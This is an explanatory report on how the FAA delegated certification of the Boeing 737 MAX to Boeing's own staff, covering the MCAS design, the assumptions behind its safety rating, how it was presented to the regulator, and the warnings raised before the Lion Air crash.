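# Boeing 737 MAX whistleblowers and the limits of delegated aviation oversight

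## How the FAA lets aircraft makers certify their own work

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in March 2017. Two of them later crashed, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots.

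Boeing employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, did much of the checking that led to the 737 MAX's approval. This practice is called delegation, and the law allows the FAA to let private persons or companies do certification work for it. Engineers at Boeing and the FAA raised concerns within this system before the crashes, and later inquiries disagreed about how far the system was to blame. The case also interests people who work on the oversight of artificial intelligence, because the companies that train the most capable AI models test and judge the safety of their own models.

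### What the FAA approves

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design once the applicant has shown that it meets the standards in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The later approvals depend on this certificate. The FAA grants a production certificate after finding that the manufacturer can build aircraft that match the approved design. An airworthiness certificate is for a single finished aircraft, and establishes that it matches its design and is in a condition to fly safely. An aircraft with a good design can still be unsafe if a worker leaves out a part during assembly.

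A maker that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Boeing did this with the MAX. The first 737 received its certificate in 1967 and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. (The staff write at one point that the MAX got its "airworthiness certificate" in March 2017. What the FAA issued that month was the amended type certificate.)

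An amended certificate limits the review to what has changed and the areas the change affects. Whether this mattered for the MAX is disputed. A range of experts told a special committee, set up by the US Secretary of Transportation after the crashes, that a new type certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned to study the MAX's certification, warned that a review confined to the change may miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew. The House staff agreed with the panel and added that working on a derivative had led Boeing's designers to think of MCAS as a separate addition. The positions are closer than they appear, because the experts were discussing how rigorous the review is and the panel was discussing how much of the aircraft it covers.

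### Showing compliance and finding it

To certify a design, the applicant must show that it complies with each of a long list of rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The applicant's engineers show compliance by producing drawings, analyses and test results that they believe prove the design meets the rule. The FAA finds compliance when someone with its authority examines this evidence and decides that it is sufficient. The FAA always remains responsible for that finding.

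Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code lets the head of the FAA hand certification work to qualified private persons. The work can include issuing certificates as well as the examinations, tests and inspections that must come first. FAA regulations define "person" to include an organization, so a company can qualify. The detailed rules are in part 183 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where subpart D covers companies. Anyone who holds such a delegation is informally called a designee and can make findings in the FAA's place.

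Formally, the FAA keeps most of its control over designees. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), designees must follow the Administrator's policies and directives, and they are "legally distinct from" their employers and act independently of them while doing delegated work. The Administrator can reverse a designee's decision and can suspend or revoke the delegation at any time and for any reason. In practice, the FAA seldom removes designees, and removal can take years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes one designee who kept the designation until the end of 2000, although the agency had begun to worry about the designee's work in 1997.

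### From named engineers to a company's system

The federal government has used private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began appointing designees under formal programmes. The most relevant programme created the role of designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the government appointed by name. Some were company employees and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an agency contact who oversaw their work.

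The agency began delegating to whole companies in the 1950s, when the industry grew faster than its staff could keep up with. It let makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers handle certification of their own products. Over the next three decades it added schemes for repair stations, airlines that developed their own repair data, and organizations that issued airworthiness approvals. The FAA itself describes this growth as piecemeal.

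The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (January 2004) proposed to standardize what companies could do on the agency's behalf and to open the arrangement to more companies. The final rule of October 2005 created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Companies could apply from November 2006, and the older company schemes ended in November 2009, when the new programme took full effect.

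Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorizes a company, which forms a unit of at least two people to do the FAA's work. The company must first write a procedures manual, approved by the FAA, that sets out what the unit may do and how the company will choose, train and audit its members. FAA staff supervise mainly by checking that this system works. Under this "systems approach", as the agency calls it, the FAA does not consider itself to have appointed the unit's members.

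Fourteen of the 36 parties who commented on the proposal opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. One commenter predicted that oversight of systems would be less specific and less technical than existing oversight, and would reduce safety over time. The FAA disagreed, saying that it already managed some delegated companies this way and that their approvals complied with the regulations. That was a reasonable answer, but the agency had started those programs for small aircraft and alterations, so they were probably a limited guide to how a company would handle an entire airliner.

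Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association took the opposite position, objecting that a systems approach left no room for the FAA to review individual unit members. The FAA compromised. It would review a company's choices until the company had shown that it could pick qualified people, and might then stop. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, which independently audits the FAA, warned that a company could end up appointing people with inadequate qualifications or a history of poor work. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported the warning in *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, published soon after the second crash.

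The FAA's reasons for delegating have hardly changed. It lacks the staff to do everything itself, and in 2005 it cited a 1993 government audit that found its certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years. A manufacturer's engineers also know their product better than outsiders do, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. Each routine finding that a designee makes frees an FAA engineer to work on designs that are new or critical to safety. A spokesman told POGO in 2019 that delegation multiplies the expertise available under strict FAA oversight, and that the agency had never let companies "self-certify their aircraft". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, said in 2006 that to free its engineers in this way, the FAA would have to keep designees to the less critical work and would need good data on the programme, because it was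 giving up direct oversight of the individuals.

The FAA has continued this approach since the crashes. Its current procedures, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), extend ODAs to some certification of pilots and other airmen, according to the business-aviation association NBAA (2025). The FAA also intends to reduce the number of individual designees over time because it finds organizations more efficient to manage, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the trade association NATA.

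### One finding, from the test to the FAA

During the MAX programme the members of Boeing's unit had the title of authorized representative; the FAA now calls them unit members. There were about 1,500 of them. Their work is easiest to follow through something small, such as a cabin panel that has to pass a burn test. (Burn-test approvals were the FAA's own example, in 2005, of the limited and repetitive work that a unit member might do.)

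Boeing starts with a certification plan, which explains how it intends to show compliance with the applicable rules. The FAA then decides which findings to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate. This decision falls to the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office ("the FAA's Boeing office" in this report), the unit that supervised Boeing's delegated work.

A Boeing engineer has a panel tested and writes up the result to show, on behalf of Boeing as the applicant, that the panel complies with FAA rules. The report goes to an authorized representative, also a Boeing employee, who must review it as an FAA engineer would and decide whether the panel complies. If the FAA has delegated this decision, the representative's finding of compliance is enough, and nobody at the agency has to repeat the work. Boeing keeps the data and a record of the decision, and the FAA may inspect both at any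 time.

If the FAA has retained a finding, one of its own engineers must study the evidence and decide. The FAA would gain little by retaining a burn test, but for a new flight-control function, its choice to retain or delegate can determine whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence closely before the aircraft carries passengers. The FAA can also delegate retained work later in a project, and it delegated a great deal on the MAX. No member of Boeing's unit may issue a certificate until the FAA has made the findings it retained.

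| | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineer who produces the data | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing managers; the authorized representative can also reject the data |
| Authorized representative who makes a delegated finding | Boeing | Boeing, under a manual that the FAA has approved | The FAA. Boeing may not interfere, though its managers supervise the representative |
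| Engineer in the FAA's Boeing office | The FAA | The FAA | Senior FAA managers |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on issues including the MAX's rudder cables.

The FAA's Boeing office was small for what it had to do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Inspector General counted 42 a year later, including 23 engineers. By either count, there were more than sixty authorized representatives for each FAA engineer. The ratio alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because the FAA had adopted a systems approach so that it would not have to watch each person. But the same engineers also had to make the findings the FAA had retained, across five Boeing aircraft families, and some were new to the work.

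### The authorized representative's two roles

An authorized representative therefore works for the company while acting on the FAA's behalf. The 2005 rule requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do their job and to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting it. This safeguard is meant to prevent what the FAA calls undue pressure, which is pressure from an employer that interferes with a representative's judgement on the FAA's behalf. However, the company that must apply the safeguard also sets the representative's salary and supervises the rest of his or her job.

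Boeing's unit was not always well separated from the company's business interests. Its lead administrator during the MAX programme was a Boeing vice president. In 2012 the Inspector General reported that members of the unit had aircraft delivery goals in their performance standards, and called this a conflict of interest. The FAA replied, in a memo that POGO quotes, that it allowed unit members to have company performance standards beyond their FAA functions. By the end of 2015, however, the FAA had required, in a settlement of several enforcement cases, that the holders of the unit's top two posts "will not advocate" for Boeing.

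A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* in 2019 that designees under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He said "that check is no longer there". This is one man's recollection, and he may remember the old system as better than it was, but his account fits the change in the rules. The FAA had appointed the earlier designees itself and dealt with them directly, whereas Boeing appointed the authorized representatives.

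The ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists a stream of individual queries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only on technical points, to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. Representatives had to decide whether a design met the rules, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that no rule required them to tell the FAA about a concern that fell short of a violation. A representative who thought that a design complied but might still be dangerous could raise the concern with colleagues at Boeing, and if they explained it away, the FAA might never hear of it.

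## 2011–2017: how MCAS passed certification

### New engines on an existing aircraft

Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more fuel-efficient engines, in December 2010. The A320 is the 737's main competitor, and Boeing had to decide whether to respond with a new aircraft or new engines for the 737. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Teal Group analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that a new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines in 2011.

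Boeing applied to the FAA for an amended type certificate in January 2012 (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020). An amended certificate narrowed the FAA's review and gave Boeing grounds for keeping old equipment. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that shows pilots which faults have occurred and helps them decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The House staff thought such a system might have eased the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

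In 2012 Boeing also sought savings by cutting 2,000 hours from the programme's avionics regression testing, which repeats tests to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. It considered cutting another 8,000 hours from work in an engineering simulator. It's hard to know whether those hours would have turned up anything about MCAS.

### The goal of avoiding simulator training

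The FAA grades the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft from level A, for which reading printed material is enough, to level E. Boeing wanted level B for pilots coming from the previous 737, which would let them train on a computer without simulator time. This saves airlines money, and Boeing had promised its customers that saving. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first US customer, agreeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

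The goal was legitimate, since pilots who move between two aircraft that handle alike have less to relearn and less to mix up. But it gave people on the programme a reason to avoid any feature that the FAA might regard as new, and to play down the new features they added. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House staff that level B was a "design objective". Boeing announced in a July 2014 press release that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the matter and while FAA staff were still questioning the assumption.

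The FAA provisionally approved level B training in August 2016. Boeing had planned for up to 16 hours of computer-based training, but the FAA estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two hours. The following month, Boeing gave its technical pilots a company award for developing the training. When colleagues again raised the possibility of simulator training in March 2017, the 737's chief technical pilot replied, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

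### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those on the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produced lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which made the nose rise more easily than it should have. A pilot who pulls an airliner towards a stall, where the wing loses much of its lift, is supposed to feel the controls getting heavier, but on the MAX they could get lighter. Boeing added software that lowered the nose automatically to correct this.

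Boeing's internal requirements document for MCAS was titled "Flaps Up High Alpha Stabilizer Trim", and the title is a fair summary if one knows that "alpha" is engineers' shorthand for angle of attack. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. Tilting it one way pushes the nose down, and tilting it the other way brings the nose up. Indonesia's accident investigators gave the rate and limit of the movement in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. In the version that airlines flew, MCAS worked like this:

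1. The flight control computer took the aircraft's speed and the angle of attack. For the angle it used one of the two sensors on the fuselage and ignored the other.
2. If the angle was above a threshold, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS started.
3. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, pushing the nose down.
4. It stopped after 2.5 degrees, or earlier if the sensor's reading fell back or the pilot pressed the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer.
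5. Using the switches reset the software. Five seconds after the pilot let go of them, MCAS could start again with another 2.5 degrees available, provided that the reading was still too high.

The last step does little harm when the sensor works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and MCAS does not activate again. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS can activate again five seconds later and keep pushing the nose down repeatedly, even when the aircraft is already diving. Pulling back on the control column stops some unwanted stabilizer movements on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. The pilots had to keep countering MCAS with the trim switches or use a separate pair of switches to cut electrical power to the stabilizer.

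After the crashes, the FAA (2022) treated four things as separate safety issues: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after a reset, how far it moved the stabilizer, and the response expected from the crew. Boeing itself had required that MCAS "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane".

### Four seconds or ten

The safety of this design depended on how fast a pilot would react when the software started for no good reason. FAA guidance assumes four seconds. (The House staff take the figure from JATR (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and from an FAA advisory circular.)

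Suppose a sensor sticks at a high reading soon after take-off, and MCAS starts once the flaps are up. MCAS moves the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it reaches its limit of 2.5 degrees after 9.3 seconds. A pilot who stops it after four seconds has about 1.1 degrees to undo. One who needs ten seconds has to undo the full 2.5 degrees, more than twice as much, in an aircraft that has been pitching down and gaining speed the whole time.

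The reset allows the error to build up. If the pilot reverses only 1 degree of the movement before releasing the trim switches, the stabilizer is still 1.5 degrees out of place when MCAS starts again five seconds later. A second full activation leaves it 4 degrees out of place.

In November 2012, according to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee's footnotes instead say that Boeing's hazard assessments determined that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic, which sounds more like a threshold than the time one pilot needed. If a professional test pilot really was that slow in a simulator, four seconds was a poor assumption for ordinary crews. If ten seconds was a scenario Boeing chose to examine, the test is not evidence of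 how fast pilots usually react, but it still establishes that Boeing knew what a slow reaction would lead to.

The version of MCAS in that simulator was also much weaker than the one in the example. It could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. If it moved at the same rate, it would have got there in just over two seconds, and a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have found the stabilizer in the same position as one who reacted after ten. What made the slow case so much worse was the time the aircraft spent diving. (Boeing had designed this first version for high speeds, at which a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect.)

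The finding appeared in at least six versions of the MCAS requirements document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives at Boeing knew of it. The House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it was not required to hand over those documents. The staff agreed but argued that it should have been.

### Why one sensor was enough

Aircraft designers classify possible failures by how severe the consequences would be, and more severe failures must be less likely. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or noticeably increases the crew's workload, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would probably destroy the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe,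 however unlikely that failure is.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That rating allows a design to rely on a single sensor if the sensor is reliable enough, and Boeing judged that this one was. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because it would have meant that one broken sensor was enough to lose the aircraft.

The "major" rating assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation in time. By Boeing's own assessment, the activation could become catastrophic if they took more than ten seconds. The case for a single sensor therefore depended on an assumption about the reaction times of pilots who had not been told that the software existed. In 2012 Boeing developed early concepts for a flight deck indicator that would show when MCAS had failed to activate, then added that function to an existing warning light. Neither would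 have shown pilots that MCAS was active when it should not have been.

Boeing's analysts identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially "catastrophic" but considered it acceptable because it was extremely remote, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to review it. According to the House committee, Boeing also did not analyse what would happen if one sensor were lost and the other then gave false readings, because it considered that combination extremely improbable, although it had determined that a delayed reaction in that situation was "potentially catastrophic".

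A bad angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings, and before certification Boeing had not tested in the simulator what happened when pilots faced all of them together with MCAS. This seems to me the weakest part of the assessment in engineering terms, since a pilot might well respond within four seconds when the stabilizer is the only problem but need much longer when several alarms go off at once.

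### A new function under an old name

The 737 already had software, called the speed trim system, that moved the stabilizer without a pilot's command. It makes small adjustments at low speeds to help keep the aircraft steady. In 2013 Boeing decided to present MCAS as part of this system.

An internal email of 4 May 2013 identified MCAS as a risk to the goal of level B training. Later that month Boeing employees opened an item on how to describe the software. In June they decided to call it "an addition to" speed trim because, according to the minutes of their meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. The House staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about it.

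The description was partly true, since both functions moved the same stabilizer and came to share a warning light. But classifying MCAS correctly meant asking what it could do to the aircraft, and the minutes record a concern with cost and training. The representative had to judge, on the FAA's behalf, a label that Boeing had chosen partly to reduce the FAA's scrutiny.

*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the Inspector General found Boeing had not identified MCAS as significant and that the FAA therefore did not focus on it. The safety assessment that Boeing submitted also left out its assumptions about how pilots would react, so even an FAA engineer who read it closely could not have questioned the assumed four-second reaction time. The Inspector General later opened an audit of how the FAA had overseen the inclusion of MCAS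 in speed trim, according to AirlineRatings' *Another Blow To Boeing 737 MAX 7 Certification*.

### The redesign and the manual

By early 2016 the MAX was flying, and Boeing found that it did not meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall at low speed. To fix this, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved a redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016 that let it act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer further. The limit on that movement rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5, because the air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed and the stabilizer has to move more to have the same effect.

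The redesign also removed a safeguard. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the first version of MCAS activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, which the aircraft measures separately. Boeing dropped the g-force requirement because an aircraft approaching a stall at low speed may not experience high g-forces. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

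Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which pilots use to look up how the aircraft's systems work. The FAA agreed, but the officials who made that decision did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's statements to them later became the subject of a criminal case. The House staff could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two requests, and the timing alone does not prove it. Different people handled the engineering and the manual, and Boeing had by then wanted to keep MCAS out of the training material for almost three years.

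Teal told the House staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that Boeing had the ten-second result. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Some of those engineers questioned the single sensor and the repeated activations, before and after the redesign.

Accounts differ on how much of the safety work Boeing redid. The Columbian reports that Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016 and again noted the danger of pilots taking more than ten seconds to react. The House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate its single- and multiple-failure analyses. Both can be right, since a hazard assessment measures how bad an event would be, while a failure analysis identifies what could cause it and how likely that is. The redesign mattered most for the failure analysis, because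 a single sensor could now trigger a much larger movement.

Boeing has maintained that the FAA had what it needed, and the Daily Herald's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* quotes a company statement that the agency "considered the final configuration and operating parameters of MCAS" during certification. There is some support for this, since the Inspector General found, according to Courthouse News, that FAA staff involved in flight testing learned of the changes. The engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, and AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents detailing the more powerful version. The engineers who could have reopened the MCAS safety assessment, and the officials who decided what pilots would read about the system, were therefore working from the old description.

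### How much the FAA delegated

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for its own engineers, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported from the Inspector General's timeline.

Many accounts give a higher figure, saying that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work. That number seems to come from *The New York Times*, which attributed it in July 2019 to an unnamed FAA official. The official was describing Boeing's certification work in general as of 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX. The 87 percent figure is a better measure of the MAX programme, but it counts all tasks equally, so a cabin panel adds as much to the total as a flight-control function. For MCAS, it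 mattered more that the FAA delegated final approval without fully understanding the system.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The report attributed this partly to poor communication and partly to FAA guidance that did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

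The committee's senior Republicans drew a similar conclusion from the earlier timeline, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Democratic staff took the fact that the FAA had followed its process as evidence that the regulatory system was broken, because an aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed twice in five months.

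The FAA agreed to all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but the Inspector General still lists two as open. The first is for the FAA to update its rule on changed designs to deal with new technology and exceptions. The second is for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training to document its approvals formally and to record what it tests in flight and what it finds.

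## 2011–2018: warnings before the first crash

People inside and outside Boeing raised concerns throughout the MAX programme, but few were about MCAS. Government auditors criticized how the FAA supervised Boeing, FAA engineers objected to the rudder cables, and a senior supervisor at the 737 factory warned about schedule pressure. The Boeing employees who questioned MCAS did so with colleagues, and the authorized representatives among them did not tell the FAA.

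### The Inspector General's audits

In November 2011, the same year Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, the Inspector General listed weaknesses in the ODA programme among the Department of Transportation's top management challenges. The auditors found that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their enforcement duties under the programme, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Some FAA offices had also failed to track or deal with company representatives who performed poorly.

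According to POGO's *Corrupted Oversight*, the Inspector General reported in 2012 that some employees in the FAA's Boeing office feared retaliation if they questioned Boeing's compliance with the rules. Some were uneasy about how close the office was to the company, and felt that the agency's leaders did not always back them "to hold Boeing accountable". The office was small, so even if "some employees" meant only a handful, they would have been a large part of the check on Boeing's work.

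Meanwhile, the FAA was trying to expand the ODA programme. Congress had told it in 2012 to resolve inconsistencies in how it certified aircraft, and the agency set up a committee to advise it. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA directorate for large aircraft, and a lead adviser in Boeing's ODA. The FAA's plans, based on the committee's recommendations, included improving and expanding the use of ODAs.

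In October 2015, the Inspector General again reported problems with the FAA's oversight. The agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to supervise ODA companies. Its engineers and inspectors also lacked the guidance, tools and data to focus on the greatest risks, and the faults they wrote up were often minor, such as paperwork errors. POGO adds that the agency was not prioritizing "the highest-risk areas", including new aircraft designs.

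The FAA had no reliable way of assigning its engineers to new and critical designs, which undercut its argument that delegation would free them for that work. About a year later, it had delegated most of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing.

Three unions representing FAA engineers and other staff objected too. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, they completed a dissent against the agency's plans to reorganize its certification service, addressed to the service's director, Dorenda Baker. They wrote that the FAA's Boeing office concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They said the plan would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and make the FAA rely more on audits after certification. The unions thought these audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design, and that any that did would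 catch it only after the aircraft had begun carrying passengers. The FAA went ahead with the reorganization in July 2017.

The unions had jobs to defend, which is a reason to treat the 60 percent figure with care, but their point about timing doesn't depend on that figure. Most of the FAA specialists who needed to know about the more powerful version of MCAS learned of it only after an aircraft had crashed.

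### The 787's batteries

FAA safety engineers had already complained to senior managers about delegation after the agency grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in January 2013, as one of them, Mike Dostert, recalls in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*. (The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* includes the paper in its appendices and dates it to July 2020, so Dostert was writing after both MAX crashes and knew how things had turned out.)

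The FAA grounded the 787 because lithium batteries had caught fire or given off smoke on two planes within a few weeks. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House committee in 2019 that a colleague had proposed during certification that the batteries be enclosed in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which concluded that the batteries would comply without an enclosure. After the fires, the FAA required an enclosure that vented outside the aircraft.

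Boeing and the FAA both said they had taken the batteries seriously. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said the FAA's certification of the aircraft had taken 200,000 hours, and Bahrami said his staff had always known of the hazards and had done their best with what they knew. But in November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, concluded that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. It also found that manufacturers had too little guidance on justifying the key assumptions in their safety assessments.

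That last finding is probably the closest anyone came to publicly warning about the MAX's certification. It came more than two years before the FAA approved the aircraft, while Boeing was assuming that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds.

### The 2015 settlement

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. Most concerned known problems that the company had failed to correct, failed to prevent from recurring, or been slow to report to the FAA. The cases involved millions of wrongly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft, and subcontractors who had falsified certification records. The FAA also found that Boeing employees who should have represented the agency under the ODA were representing the company instead.

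The FAA settled all 13 cases in December 2015. Boeing paid $12 million and accepted up to $24 million in further penalties if it failed to meet its obligations over the next five years. It also agreed to set up a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause accidents. FAA Administrator Michael Huerta said Boeing had already made several of the improvements.

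The House staff considered these sums insignificant next to Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion between 2010 and 2015. Gross profit leaves out many costs, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but $36 million was still very little for a company of Boeing's size. The threat of further penalties could have mattered more than the first payment, because it gave the FAA a way to hold Boeing to its promises. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some obligations and that the FAA had not imposed those penalties.

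The settlement was a warning about Boeing's habits more than about the MAX. None of the House staff's examples involved MCAS, but Boeing was slow to report known problems to the FAA while also choosing most of the people who made findings on the agency's behalf.

### Questions from Boeing's engineers

In 2013 a Boeing engineer suggested fitting the MAX with synthetic airspeed, a computer's estimate of the aircraft's speed that pilots can compare with the measured speed. The 787 already had it. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it could have jeopardized the programme's goal of avoiding simulator training.

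It is uncertain whether an independent estimate of airspeed would have prevented the crashes. Both involved a false angle-of-attack reading. The estimate might have helped the pilots make sense of conflicting instruments, since a warning about disagreeing airspeed readings appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. It would not have stopped MCAS unless Boeing had also connected the two systems. The decision is stronger evidence of how the training goal affected the programme, because managers rejected a safety feature partly on the grounds that pilots might need to train for it.

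On 17 December 2015, an authorized representative asked in an internal email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". This is the first known question about MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. Boeing nevertheless delivered the MAX with that design.

When that email was sent, Boeing had not yet made MCAS more powerful, so a colleague could reasonably have answered that one bad sensor would do little harm. The redesign three months later made that answer wrong, but Boeing did not redo the failure analyses that would have shown this.

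In February 2016, a representative complained to colleagues about a different problem. Boeing was preparing plans ahead of the official flight tests, and some groups explained in detail how they would get from testing to certification, while others gave no detail. The representative described a "crisis in confidence", writing that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)". This email was also internal, so the person best placed to warn the FAA that it might not understand Boeing's plans raised the concern with Boeing colleagues instead.

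The most specific warning came after a June 2016 test flight on which the pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept moving the stabilizer the other way. Within two days, an authorized representative raised concerns about the repeated activations and the possible effects of a faulty angle-of-attack reading. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns.

On 16 June another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far from the position needed for steady flight.

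This is close to what happened in both crashes. The colleague had worked out what could go wrong but did not classify it as a danger, perhaps because Boeing expected pilots to deal with MCAS long before the error had built up. Boeing reviewed the matter, made minor adjustments to the software and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Boeing's requirement that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft, since a Boeing test pilot had just struggled to trim the plane.

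Boeing did act on some problems. During a test flight in March 2016, the pilot accidentally triggered the switch that controls fuel to one of the engines, and the engine shut down. The aircraft returned safely. A former employee told the House staff that some senior officials were reluctant to fix the switch, but that the company eventually did. The shutdown was difficult to dismiss because it had happened in flight, whereas taking the MCAS concerns as seriously required Boeing's staff to imagine a sensor failure that had not yet happened and a pilot who was slower than the guidance assumed.

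### The sensor-disagreement alert

In August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers, Boeing told a supplier that one of the aircraft's standard warnings did not work on most of the fleet. The warning, called AOA Disagree, is meant to alert pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. The software had made it work only on aircraft with a separate display that airlines could buy as an option, and more than 80 percent of the fleet lacked that display.

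Boeing later blamed the supplier, Collins Aerospace. But Boeing had tested this version of the software in July 2015 and approved it without noticing the fault.

Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert, so that the fix could go out with a later model, the MAX 10. An authorized representative agreed to the delay and did not tell the FAA. Boeing also drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and its supplier wrongly believed that the airlines knew. In August 2018, a year after Boeing had reported the fault, it gave Lion Air an operations manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

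On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a working alert might have shown the crew that an angle-of-attack sensor was giving false readings. The captain reported other warnings in the maintenance log. If the log had also included this one, a mechanic might have checked the right part before the aircraft flew again. The alert would not have revealed to the pilots that MCAS existed, or stopped the software.

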